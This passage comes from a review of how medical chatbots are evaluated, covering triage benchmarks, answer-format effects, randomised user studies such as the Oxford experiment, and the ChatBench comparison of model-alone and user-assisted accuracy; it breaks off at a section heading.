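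The experiment had changed several things at once, which weakened its apparently strong support for the reviewer's objection. Some patient-style messages left out measurements, and the researchers had removed the exam-style instructions along with the answer letters. Language models had also written the cases, under a doctor's direction. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with the original 60 vignettes and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They rewrote each case in a patient's language without changing the facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. Two language models then read the free-text answers and assigned each one a letter.

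| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's language | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The first experiment's result did not hold up. Patient-style messages with free-text answers now gave the lowest accuracy of the four combinations, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that natural interaction generally "rescues" triage. The last column still supports a narrower version of their objection. Given the same patient-style messages, the same models under-triaged 21% of emergencies when they had to choose a letter and 50% when they answered freely.

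The free-text errors were less alarming than 50% suggests because in every one, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the judges scored as C instead of D. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis case without test results told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so the benchmark would count this reply as a missed emergency even though a patient without a meter who followed it would go to the emergency department.

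By a keyword count, 60% of all the free-text replies made the decision depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that stops after one reply cannot score either kind of reply well. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest letting the model ask questions and answering them from a prewritten script.

The answer key is also open to dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three doctors agreed closely with each other, and their supplement cites asthma guidelines to support counting low oxygen, a reduced peak flow and raised carbon dioxide as signs of impending respiratory failure. The doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think that both versions of the asthma case required a trip to the emergency department, and rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. One doctor's review of a small sample that the researchers deliberately weighted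 towards difficult cases does not overturn the key. But a score of "52% of emergencies missed" means less if doctors disagree about whether the case behind most of the errors was an emergency.

Answer format cannot fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors, however. On the asthma case with measurements, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16. Both tests required a letter as the answer, so the difference probably comes from the product or the smaller model it ran on, GPT-5 mini. The comparison is rough, because the six models saw only the plain version of each case, without the misleading remarks or obstacles to care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefer to compare their results only with ChatGPT Health's four answers to those plain versions, one of which recommended too low a level of care. They did not test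 ChatGPT Health itself, so they have not shown that it would have done better in another format.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health inconsistently displayed a banner directing people to a suicide helpline. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal test results, even though the patient was in the same danger. Across seven such scenarios, the banner did not appear more reliably for patients at higher risk.

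Their argument that real users would get no better results is harder to accept. In their own emergency cases, 56% of ChatGPT Health's responses under-triaged the patient when the case included test results, compared with 47% when it did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that fuller information made the product safer. A conversation can also bring out facts that a single message lacks. Users may well make the results worse, as they did in the Oxford experiment, but a test without users can't show by how much.

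### How far the format and the cases move the score

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate a model's ability. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) cites an experiment by Griot and colleagues in which models beat doctors on questions about fictional medicine. The models had no real knowledge to draw on, so they must have found clues in the questions and options. The same paper kept the clinical text fixed and found that the multiple-choice format helped some openly available models and hurt others. For one small model, shuffling which letter stood for which option restored its accuracy to the free-text level, so the letters, rather than the case itself, had apparently caused the extra errors.

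The instructions given to a model also affect its accuracy. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how urgently it needs attention, one model reached 90% accuracy, the highest in the study, though on a single run.

Forcing chatbots to answer with a letter doesn't always make them miss many emergencies, though. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) also made chatbots choose from A to D, but found that they under-triaged only 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies. The test had 112 vignettes, 28 of them emergencies, a much wider range of cases than the 52% was based on. In 97% of their mistakes, the chatbots recommended more urgent care than the case needed. They were right on only about 20% of the cases that needed an assessment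 within a week, and usually erred by recommending something faster.

A language model had turned each of these vignettes into a message to the chatbot, with instructions to include every fact needed for the right answer. The typical message was 564 words long. Someone in a psychiatric crisis may not write that much or know which facts matter. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that later tests should require the chatbot to draw out the information through conversation.

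Newer models still miss some emergencies in written tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems and lung disease. In the 50 high-risk responses from each model, the under-triage rate was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. The 5.5%, the 52% and these three rates come from tests with different illnesses, prompts and answer keys, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about whether chatbots are getting safer.

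### Sampling cases from real patients

Taking cases from people who actually wanted advice makes the choice of cases less arbitrary. Marvin Kopka and Markus Feufel, who study how people use symptom checkers, helped develop a method for doing this, following Brunswik's idea of representative design. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) describes the resulting set of 45 vignettes. The cases come from an online community where people had described their symptoms and asked whether and where to seek care. The developers chose them so that the mix of urgency levels and symptoms matched the mix among people who look for such advice online. Two doctors rated each case independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

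The set contains 30 cases that need a doctor but not urgently, 13 that people can manage themselves, and only 2 emergencies. Kopka and colleagues gave each case ten times to 22 ChatGPT models, the latest being GPT-5.2, and asked them to choose one of these three categories. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were not more accurate overall than older ones.

The models' average accuracy on this set was about 70%, only slightly above the 67% that a program would score by answering "see a doctor, but not urgently" every time, which is the right answer for 30 of the 45 cases. Such a program would miss both emergencies and never tell anyone that they could stay at home. Almost all the models were safer than that, because they recognised both emergencies every time. Most of their errors came from sending people with minor complaints to a doctor. Several never recommended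 self-care, so their advice could not help users work out whether they needed a doctor.

Kopka and colleagues also raised the score by about 4 points on average by running each case ten times and keeping the least urgent answer. This works because the models are usually too cautious and the set contains few emergencies. The method could be fatal for people who really are ill, and Kopka and colleagues warn users against it. A rule can therefore improve accuracy even on realistic cases and still be a bad way to advise patients.

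Dangerous cases are rare, so a representative sample may include only two emergencies, far too few to estimate how often a model misses one. Researchers can solve this by also testing the model on a much larger set of emergencies and reporting the two results separately, since a combined average would hide the errors that matter most.

*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a German project that builds cases from the records of the country's medical on-call service. Those records cover only people who contacted the service, and they store many details as ticks on a fixed list or as broad ranges. The records are a better guide to how common different complaints are than to how people would describe them to a chatbot.

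### What people ask, and through which product

Even a test that sampled symptoms perfectly would leave out most of what people want from a chatbot. Outside medicine, *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 6,000 real questions about climate change with those in the ClimaQA benchmark. A language model labelled each question by topic, purpose and the form of answer it called for.

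About 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, compared with roughly 20% of users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing. They also asked about climate policy and the move to clean energy, which the benchmark hardly covered because it concentrated on atmospheric science. When Liu and colleagues compared only questions about atmospheric science, the differences in purpose and form remained.

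The comparison is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Both sets of benchmark questions come from ClimaQA, whose developers generated them from graduate textbooks, so it is not surprising that they differ from the public's questions. Half of the user questions came from one French service that specialises in climate. Still, a model could score very well on ClimaQA and do poorly on most of what these users asked for.

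Benchmarks can also test a different product from the one people use. Most evaluators send questions through the developer interface, which lets a program query a model directly. The public mostly uses the chat website, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and web search. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant the same 401 questions about social bias and safety through both the developer interface and the website, with and without search, three times in each condition.

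The two interfaces differed by only 2 or 3 points in accuracy. Turning on search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points and, on one of the two benchmarks, reversed which interface did better. In some conditions, up to 21% of the questions got different answers when the researchers repeated them. A person who asks once gets only one of those answers, and the average score doesn't show how much they vary.

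Encarnación and colleagues used no medical questions, so the size of the effect could be quite different for questions about symptoms. Their results are still a reason to value the ChatGPT Health test's use of the consumer website. Kopka and colleagues and Fraile Navarro and colleagues used developer interfaces, which made repeated testing easier but did not show how the consumer product would have answered.

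### Tests that resemble a consultation

Some recent tests don't score answers by a single letter. The best known is probably OpenAI's HealthBench, first published in 2025. According to the *Peer Review File*, 262 doctors listed the kinds of situation it should cover, and its developers turned these into 5,000 synthetic conversations. The model writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grading program marks it against criteria written by doctors. A reply can earn credit for asking about a missing fact or for explaining when to go to hospital. Neither could earn credit in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, because they scored only the letter.

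This makes HealthBench a much better test of whether a reply is good than an exam is, but no patient receives the reply. If a woman mentions only her swollen calf, the model can earn points for asking whether she is short of breath, but the test ends before she can answer. The situations also come from doctors' ideas of what patients ask, which may differ from what patients really ask, much as the climate questions did.

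Microsoft tested its MAI-DxO system and a group of generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they could ask questions, get answers and order tests. The system diagnosed far more of the cases correctly than the physicians did.

The system had to work out which facts it needed instead of receiving them all at the start, which avoids one of the main objections to vignettes. The results are strong evidence that AI can outperform generalist physicians at diagnosing cases like these when both work from the same simulated material.

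However, the study compares MAI-DxO with doctors, so it doesn't measure how much the system would help people who use it. Doctors using it might do better than either alone, or they might overrule it when it was right. A simulated case provides its findings to anyone who asks for them, but a patient at home would have to notice a symptom and understand the question about it.

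## Randomised experiments with people seeking medical advice

To measure directly how much a chatbot helps, researchers can randomly assign people to use one or do without. Random assignment spreads education, health knowledge and patience evenly across the groups, so a large difference in their answers most likely comes from the chatbot. In the Oxford experiment, Bean and colleagues used this method to compare three chatbots with the sources people normally use.

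### How the Oxford experiment worked

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults in the late summer and autumn of 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups, each with roughly the demographic mix of the country. Three groups each used a different model through a chat window, without knowing which. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, chosen for its large number of users; Meta's Llama 3, which anyone can download and adapt; and Cohere's Command R+, which searched the internet before answering. The control group used their usual sources.

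Each person worked through one or two of the ten written cases, until every group had produced 600 responses. The cases ranged from a common cold and hay fever to a clot in the lungs and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). For each case, participants said which healthcare service they needed and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that decision. The first answer was right only if it matched the doctors' choice. The second was right if at least one of the conditions was on the doctors' list.

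The researchers also gave each model the full text of each case 60 times and asked it the same two questions.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
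| People using their usual sources | about 47% | about 43% |

The control group's 47% success rate is estimated from the odds ratio. Its odds of naming a relevant condition (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.45 to 2.13. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, their odds were 0.5, so the control group's were 0.88, which is a success rate of 47%. Assistance therefore lowered the success rate on this question by about 13 percentage points. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

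None of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the correct disposition. Most people in each of the four groups chose wrongly, and they tended to choose less urgent care than the case needed.

### Naming a condition and deciding what to do

The large gap between the models (95%) and their users (34%) was in naming conditions. On disposition, users scored only about 12 points lower on average than the models alone, and for Llama 3 the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

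Even when given the full case, the models were not very good at choosing a disposition. If every participant had copied the model's answer, about 56% would have been right, 13 points more than in the control group. For Llama 3, the gain would have been about 6 points. The models' near-perfect scores on naming conditions therefore greatly overstate how much accuracy on dispositions could have been lost in conversation with users.

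Other studies have found a similarly small advantage for language models over lay people. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care. Language models working alone were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and lay people in 47.3% to 62.4%.

Disposition is arguably the more important of the two outcomes. Someone with a clot in the lungs who goes straight to hospital will probably get the right treatment without knowing what a pulmonary embolism is. The Oxford experiment detected no effect on disposition, which does not show that chatbots made it worse. On their research group's web page, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots". That fits the result for naming conditions but goes further than the result for disposition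 allows.

The study also can't rule out a small effect of the chatbots on disposition. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 6 percentage points either way, so a real gain or loss of four or five points could easily have gone undetected. A difference of that size would matter a good deal for a service with millions of users.

An earlier experiment in Germany helps explain why the gain on disposition might be close to zero. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 lay people one of 27 cases in March 2024. The cases came from real people's descriptions of their symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then chose again after reading advice on the case from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app built for assessing symptoms.

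The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not make mistakes by leaving any out. Participants who read ChatGPT's advice were right 54.8% of the time before reading it and 54.2% afterwards. Those who read Ada's advice improved from 53.2% to 64.5%.

Most of Ada's advantage came from cases that people could safely manage at home. Participants recognised 13.1% of these before reading Ada's advice and 36.9% afterwards. With ChatGPT, the figure fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. More people recognised the emergencies after reading ChatGPT's advice, but too few had been given an emergency case for the increase to be statistically significant.

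This result suggests that even a chatbot that has all the facts can fail to improve decisions if its advice is too cautious for the cases. The Ada group did benefit, which shows that software can help lay people. The German team interviewed another 24 people who used one of the two tools themselves. Some found the range of possible diagnoses so confusing or alarming that they decided to see a doctor quickly.

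Participants in the British experiment tended to choose care that was not urgent enough, while those in the German experiment rarely chose self-care when it was right. A cautious chatbot might therefore reduce the first kind of error but increase the second, which is a good reason to report them separately, as Bean and colleagues did.

### How the scoring rule affects the gap

The rule for naming conditions gives full credit for one match, however long the list is, and deducts nothing for wrong answers, so longer lists have an advantage. In the Oxford experiment, about 39% of the conditions that participants named were on the doctors' list. If each condition had an independent 39% chance of being right, a list of one would succeed 39% of the time, a list of two 63%, and a list of three 77%. In practice, longer lists would still have an advantage, but a smaller one, because a person who is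 wrong about one condition is often wrong about the next.

Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, even though the question asked for all of them. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this made the scoring rule close to requiring a single right answer. A chatbot that listed four or five conditions in response to the same question would have found the test much easier. Some of the 60-point gap between the models and their users therefore probably comes from how many conditions each listed.

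A relevant condition came up in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, so some of the models' accuracy was lost before any participant wrote a list. Comparing the conversations with the models' accuracy on their own is imperfect, because a model may suggest fewer conditions in a chat than when someone asks it for all of them.

The rule matters less when comparing chatbot users with the control group, because people in both groups answered the same question. It could still favour one group if its members wrote longer lists. Spelling is unlikely to have made much difference. The scoring program accepted small variations, and when the researchers checked it against 200 answers scored by hand, it made only two errors in each direction.

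A fairer comparison between people and models would limit both to the same number of conditions. Until someone does this with the Oxford cases, the difference of minus 13 points measures what went wrong better than the 60-point gap does.

### The comparison with exam questions

Bean and colleagues also checked whether an existing benchmark would have predicted their results. They selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their cases from MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They then scored each model separately on the questions that matched each case, which gave 30 combinations of model and case.

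The exam score was higher than the users' accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and case for naming conditions, and in 26 of the 30 for disposition (what care to seek). In several combinations, the model answered more than 80% of the matching exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it got the case right. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' accuracy.

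The higher exam scores alone are not very informative, because picking an answer from a list is a different task from naming a condition unprompted, and there is no reason to expect the two percentages to be equal. The lack of correlation is better evidence against using the exam as a guide. If a model's score on gallstone questions barely predicts how well people using that model will handle a case of gallstones, a developer can't use the score to decide which illnesses need more work.

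However, some of these scores are based on very few questions. Only 10 were on subarachnoid haemorrhage and only 6 on tinnitus, where one more right answer would raise a model's score by 17 points. Random error from such small samples pushes correlations towards zero.

Three models are too few to show whether higher-scoring models generally help people more, but the limited evidence looks discouraging. When tested alone, GPT-4o chose the right disposition 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. Yet the reported test statistics imply that users of all three models chose correctly at rates within about 2 percentage points of the control group's. The experiment therefore gives a hospital no evidence that picking GPT-4o over Llama 3 for its higher disposition score would help patients choose better.

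### Objections to the experiment

The experiment was meant to find out whether chatbots improve on what people already do, so it was right to let the control group search the web, even if that might seem like too much help. In a survey afterwards, the control group reported relying more on search engines and less on language models than the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups did, so most people seem to have followed their instructions.

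This comparison will be harder to repeat. Bean and colleagues note that AI-written summaries above search results were in limited use when they collected their data. Someone who searches for their symptoms now may read an answer from a language model without opening a chatbot. A new experiment with the same instructions could then be comparing two ways of using AI.

The participants had little at stake. They were not ill, and they received £2.25 whether or not they thought hard about the case. Low effort would probably reduce accuracy in every group, which could help to explain why most people chose the wrong disposition. It is a weaker explanation for the difference between the groups in naming conditions, because the control group received the same fee. Low effort could explain that difference only if people were less careful with a chatbot than with a search engine, which is possible but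 would itself be an effect of using a chatbot.

Role-playing is a more serious concern. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, points out in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may describe made-up symptoms differently from their own. This could shift the results in either direction. A woman with a swollen calf can press it and say where it hurts, while a participant can only reread the text. But the text contains every important fact, including some that a real patient might not have noticed. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, but concede that this leaves out the urgency and stress of a frightening illness.

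The study also used only ten cases. The 600 responses in each group show fairly precisely how people handled those ten, but recruiting more people would not show how people would handle other cases. The researchers deliberately chose common conditions and accept that results might differ for rare illnesses or unusual symptoms. A chatbot could plausibly be more useful there, since a search engine works best when people already have some idea what to search for.

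The connection to two of the models failed for a time during the experiment, so the researchers replaced 98 participants and changed their rule for when to stop collecting data. Another 101 people dropped out after being assigned to groups, in similar numbers from each. The researchers had registered the plan for the human experiment in advance, but they added the tests of the models alone later, so the comparison between models and users was not part of the original plan. Neither the connection failure nor the late addition of these tests seems likely to have produced the main result.

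Companies and commentators most often object that the models tested are out of date. According to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, the experiment also left out models that reason at length before answering, and it used the developer interface instead of the consumer products. In an article in The Star, an OpenAI spokesperson said that current ChatGPT models are significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The claim about follow-up questions is more relevant, because the older models could already name the conditions.

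Bean and colleagues agree that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using those models would also do better or whether the gap would just become more obvious. One of the researchers is more definite in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, citing studies of triage with newer models as a sign that the same problems remain.

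Newer models still give unreliable advice on where to seek care. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that GPT-5 gave both right and wrong recommendations for 42% of cases when researchers entered the same text several times. The test did not involve users, so it doesn't show whether people now find it easier to describe their symptoms or to recognise a good suggestion.

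### Experiments with newer models

No published experiment appears to have compared lay people's medical decisions with and without a current model, so whether the gap has narrowed since 2024 is unknown. The closest to this is a Chinese trial that finished in July 2025. Its registry record contains no results, and the researchers do not appear to have published any elsewhere.

The trial's design addresses several objections to the Oxford experiment. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 adults from mainland China. Each read one of 48 short cases, listed up to three possible causes in order of likelihood, and chose one of four levels of care. Participants then used either a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek or an ordinary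 search engine, and answered again. The team also gave the cases to 33 doctors and to four models working alone, including DeepSeek's r1 and OpenAI's o1, which both reason before they answer.

The trial has almost five times as many cases as the Oxford experiment, so its results should depend less on any one case. Participants may list at most three causes, which limits the advantage of a long list, and the researchers will also report how often the first cause listed is right. Because each person answers twice, the researchers can count how many people the chatbot corrects and how many it misleads.

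The team registered this trial in November 2025, more than four months after the last participant had finished, according to the registry record reproduced in Syfrah (2025). The record therefore can't prove that the researchers chose their main outcomes before seeing the data. They also excluded anyone who took less than three minutes with the search engine or less than six minutes with the chatbot. If people who hurry make more mistakes, the stricter cutoff for the chatbot group could make the chatbot look better than it is.

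In an experiment run just after the Oxford one, Simmich (2025, *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*) asked 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to find services and benefits for people in invented situations, such as a man in a wheelchair who needed help with taxi fares. Those who used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web, scored 68.2% on average, and those who used Google scored 65.9%.

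Copilot's users did clearly better on two of the eight tasks. For example, 84% of them found the right government service for applying for care in old age, compared with 58% of Google's users. They also listed more of the conditions for receiving a mobility allowance, 4.7 out of 6 compared with 3.4 for Google's users. The scoring did not penalise wrong or unnecessary information, and the typical answer from a Copilot user was more than twice as long as one from a Google user. The Oxford experiment had the same problem, but here it may have favoured the people with the chatbot.

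People can look up the answers to these tasks, and the scenario states what the person needs. That may be why Copilot users did at least as well as Google users overall, while Oxford participants with a chatbot named fewer relevant conditions than those without one. But there were so few participants that the overall difference of about 2 points between Copilot and Google is weak evidence that either is better.

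*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the largest study of people with real symptoms. It recruited 13,917 users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini models and described their own symptoms to it. One chatbot let users lead the conversation. Two asked the questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when an illness began and how bad it is. The other two chose their own questions.

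Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other professional, which the researchers used as the right answer. A chatbot's answer counted as correct if that diagnosis was among the five possibilities it suggested. The four chatbots that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead the conversation. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard medical questions and 72.1% with questions the chatbot chose, a difference that could be due to chance.

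This is good evidence that having the chatbot ask more questions can fix part of the problem in the Oxford experiment. People may not mind waiting longer for an answer. In interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), lay people with their own health questions valued a chatbot that asked for background first, even if the answer came several turns later.

Breda and colleagues also found that the AI's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. The doctors could not ask their own questions, though asking questions is a large part of how they normally reach a diagnosis. The result is evidence that the AI makes good use of a written conversation, but it doesn't show that a patient would get a worse diagnosis by talking to a doctor.

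A more basic limitation of the study is that every participant used a chatbot, so there is no unassisted accuracy to compare with when judging whether chatbots help people. The reported diagnoses come from fewer than 9% of the participants, and people who went to a doctor may have had different illnesses from those who didn't.

The chatbots in the Google study were not clearly more accurate than the 2024 chatbots in the Oxford study. In the Google study, the right diagnosis was among the five suggestions 77.7% of the time. The Oxford chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, while suggesting only about two conditions in each. These figures are not directly comparable, because any of several conditions counted as correct for each case in the Oxford study, and only the reported diagnosis counted in the Google study. A user who receives five suggestions also has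 more to choose from, and the Google researchers did not measure which one people believed or whether it changed their decision to see a doctor.

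## The same exam questions with and without a user

The Oxford experiment compared models' scores on exam questions with people's answers to written cases, so some of the mismatch may come from the difference between the tasks. Researchers can remove that difference by giving people the exam questions themselves. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues introduced this method in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) as part of HALIE, a framework for testing language models with users. They had 342 online workers answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, half with help from a model and half without, and compared their answers with the models' own. HALIE used only 30 questions. ChatBench, a later study by Chang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, used 396, enough to test separately several things people mean by saying a benchmark predicts usefulness.

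### Four things a benchmark might predict

1. How accurate people will be with the model. If the model scores 80% alone, its users should get about 80% of the questions right.
2. Which questions will go well. Users should do better on the questions the model usually gets right, even if their average is lower than the model's.
3. How much people will gain. Users should improve most on their unassisted accuracy where the model scores highest.
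4. Which model will help more. Of two models, the one with the higher score should leave its users better off.

A benchmark can overstate how accurately people answer questions with a model's help and still rank models correctly. Suppose two models score 70% and 90% alone, and people who use them get 50% and 55% of the questions right. The scores overstate assisted accuracy by 20 and 35 points, but a company that picked the higher-scoring model would still get the more helpful one.

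### The ChatBench experiment

The 396 questions cover elementary, high school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios. For the main study, Chang and colleagues recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific. Each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. About half could use the chatbot immediately on those nine questions, and the others first tried each one alone. Everyone earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The researchers prevented participants from copying and pasting the questions, because people asking their own questions usually have no text to paste. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilots.

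The researchers also gave each question to each model 50 times in two formats. In the letter-only format, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, it received the question and the options and could reply in any form, and GPT-4o then extracted the answer. The table shows the results for people who went straight to the chatbot.

| Model and subject | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People unassisted | People assisted | Gain (points) |
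|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 74% | 99% | 78% | 92% | 14 |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 49% | 85% | 41% | 70% | 29 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 44% | 73% | 28% | 52% | 24 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96% | 97% | 55% | 84% | 29 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 80% | 72% | 73% | 79% | 6 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 43% | 88% | 81% | 86% | 5 |
| Llama, high school maths | 30% | 64% | 45% | 62% | 17 |
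| Llama, college maths | 30% | 41% | 40% | 46% | 6 |
| Llama, physics | 57% | 62% | 46% | 67% | 21 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 31% | 49% | 79% | 72% | −7 |

### How accurate people are with the model

When models could reply only with a letter, their scores differed from the accuracy of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points, and were usually lower. On elementary mathematics, Llama scored 43% this way, while people who used it got 86% right. A model that has to answer immediately can't write out its calculations, as it normally does in a conversation.

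Free-text scoring reduced the average error to 10 points, so about half of the original error came from the answer format. A developer can remove that half without recruiting anyone. The remaining error varies in size and direction. In mathematics and physics, GPT-4o's free-text score was 7 to 21 points higher than its users' accuracy, while Llama's was within 5 points of its users' accuracy. On moral scenarios, Llama scored 49% and its users 72%, probably because people already knew most of the answers and ignored some bad advice. A fixed correction, such as subtracting 10 points from every score, would therefore not make these scores good estimates of assisted accuracy.

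### Which questions go well

Chang and colleagues then correlated the model's free-text accuracy on each question with its users' accuracy on the same question. The correlation was 0.45 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 for those who first tried answering alone.

Even a perfect predictor would not have reached a correlation of 1 in this study, so 0.45 is not as weak as it looks. The dataset has, on average, only four or five assisted answers per question for each model and each way of using it, so luck has a large effect on the measured accuracy.

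Suppose that model-alone accuracy predicts assisted accuracy perfectly. Model-alone and assisted accuracy are both 80% on half of the questions and both 40% on the other half, and five people answer each question. By chance, three or fewer of the five will be right on about a quarter of the 80% questions, and three or more will be right on almost a third of the 40% questions. The measured accuracies of the two halves therefore overlap even though the true ones don't, and the correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' measured accuracy is about 0.71. With fifty people per question, it would be 0.95.

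The general rule, when only one of the two measures is noisy, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in the noisy measure that is real. In the example, the true accuracies vary around their average of 60% by 20 points either way, which is a variance of 0.04. The luck of having only five people adds another 0.04. Half of the variation is real, and the square root of 0.5 is 0.71. This maximum is called the noise ceiling. If a study of this size found a correlation of 0.45, dividing by 0.71 would give an estimated true correlation of 0.63.

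Chang and colleagues used simulation to find the ceiling for their own data. For each question, they simulated as many answers as they had real ones, each with the same chance of being right as the model's free-text answers, and then calculated the correlation. It ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 over 100 repetitions. This ceiling is higher than the one in the example because the model got many questions right either almost always or almost never, so chance had little effect on those scores. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.45 by a ceiling of 0.9 gives a true correlation of about 0.5.

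That ceiling may be slightly too high, because luck affects people's scores more than the simulation assumes if their true accuracies are less extreme than the model's. But even with a ceiling of 0.71, the corrected correlation would be far below 1, so noise does not explain most of the mismatch. The model's accuracy gives some indication of which questions people will do well on, but a developer who relied on it would still misjudge many of them.

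### How much people gain

The correlation with the gain was lower still, at 0.26 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.27 for those who tried alone first. These correlations were low even though people did better with the chatbot in nine of the ten rows of the table. The one loss could easily be due to chance. People who tried each question alone first corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If half of their first answers were right, they would correct 27 and spoil 5 in every 100, a gain of 22 points.

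The figure of 0.26 probably makes benchmarks look worse than they are. The gain is the difference between two noisy accuracy measurements, so its ceiling is likely to be lower than 0.88. Chang and colleagues did not calculate a ceiling for it. Model-alone accuracy is also a poor predictor of the gain because the gain depends on how much people already know. If 95% of people already know the answer, even a perfect model can add only 5 points. GPT-4o was almost always right on elementary mathematics, but people gained only 14 points there, compared with 29 in high school mathematics, where the model was less accurate but people needed more help.

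The model's lead, meaning its free-text accuracy minus people's unassisted accuracy, predicts the gain better than model-alone accuracy does. Across the ten rows of the table, the lead has a correlation of 0.96 with the gain, compared with 0.52 for model-alone accuracy. People gained roughly half a point for each extra point of lead. Some of the correlation between lead and gain arises because both subtract unassisted accuracy. The table also has only ten rows, and they are averages for whole subjects, which are much less noisy than single questions. Even so, a benchmark score seems to be much more informative about the gain if someone has also measured how well people do alone.

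Research on a much wider range of tasks has found the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people gained much more from an AI that was better at the task than they were than from one that was worse. People with AI in these experiments also did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The studies compared differ in many other ways, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so the sizes are approximate.

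The Oxford experiment is a clear exception. Its models led by nearly 50 points in naming relevant conditions, but their users still did worse than people who used their usual sources. Two differences in design may explain much of the contrast. ChatBench participants had a complete question with four possible answers, so they knew what to ask and could recognise an answer. The ChatBench comparison group could not look anything up. The gains in the table are therefore evidence about people who have a well-defined question and no other help.

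### Which model helps more

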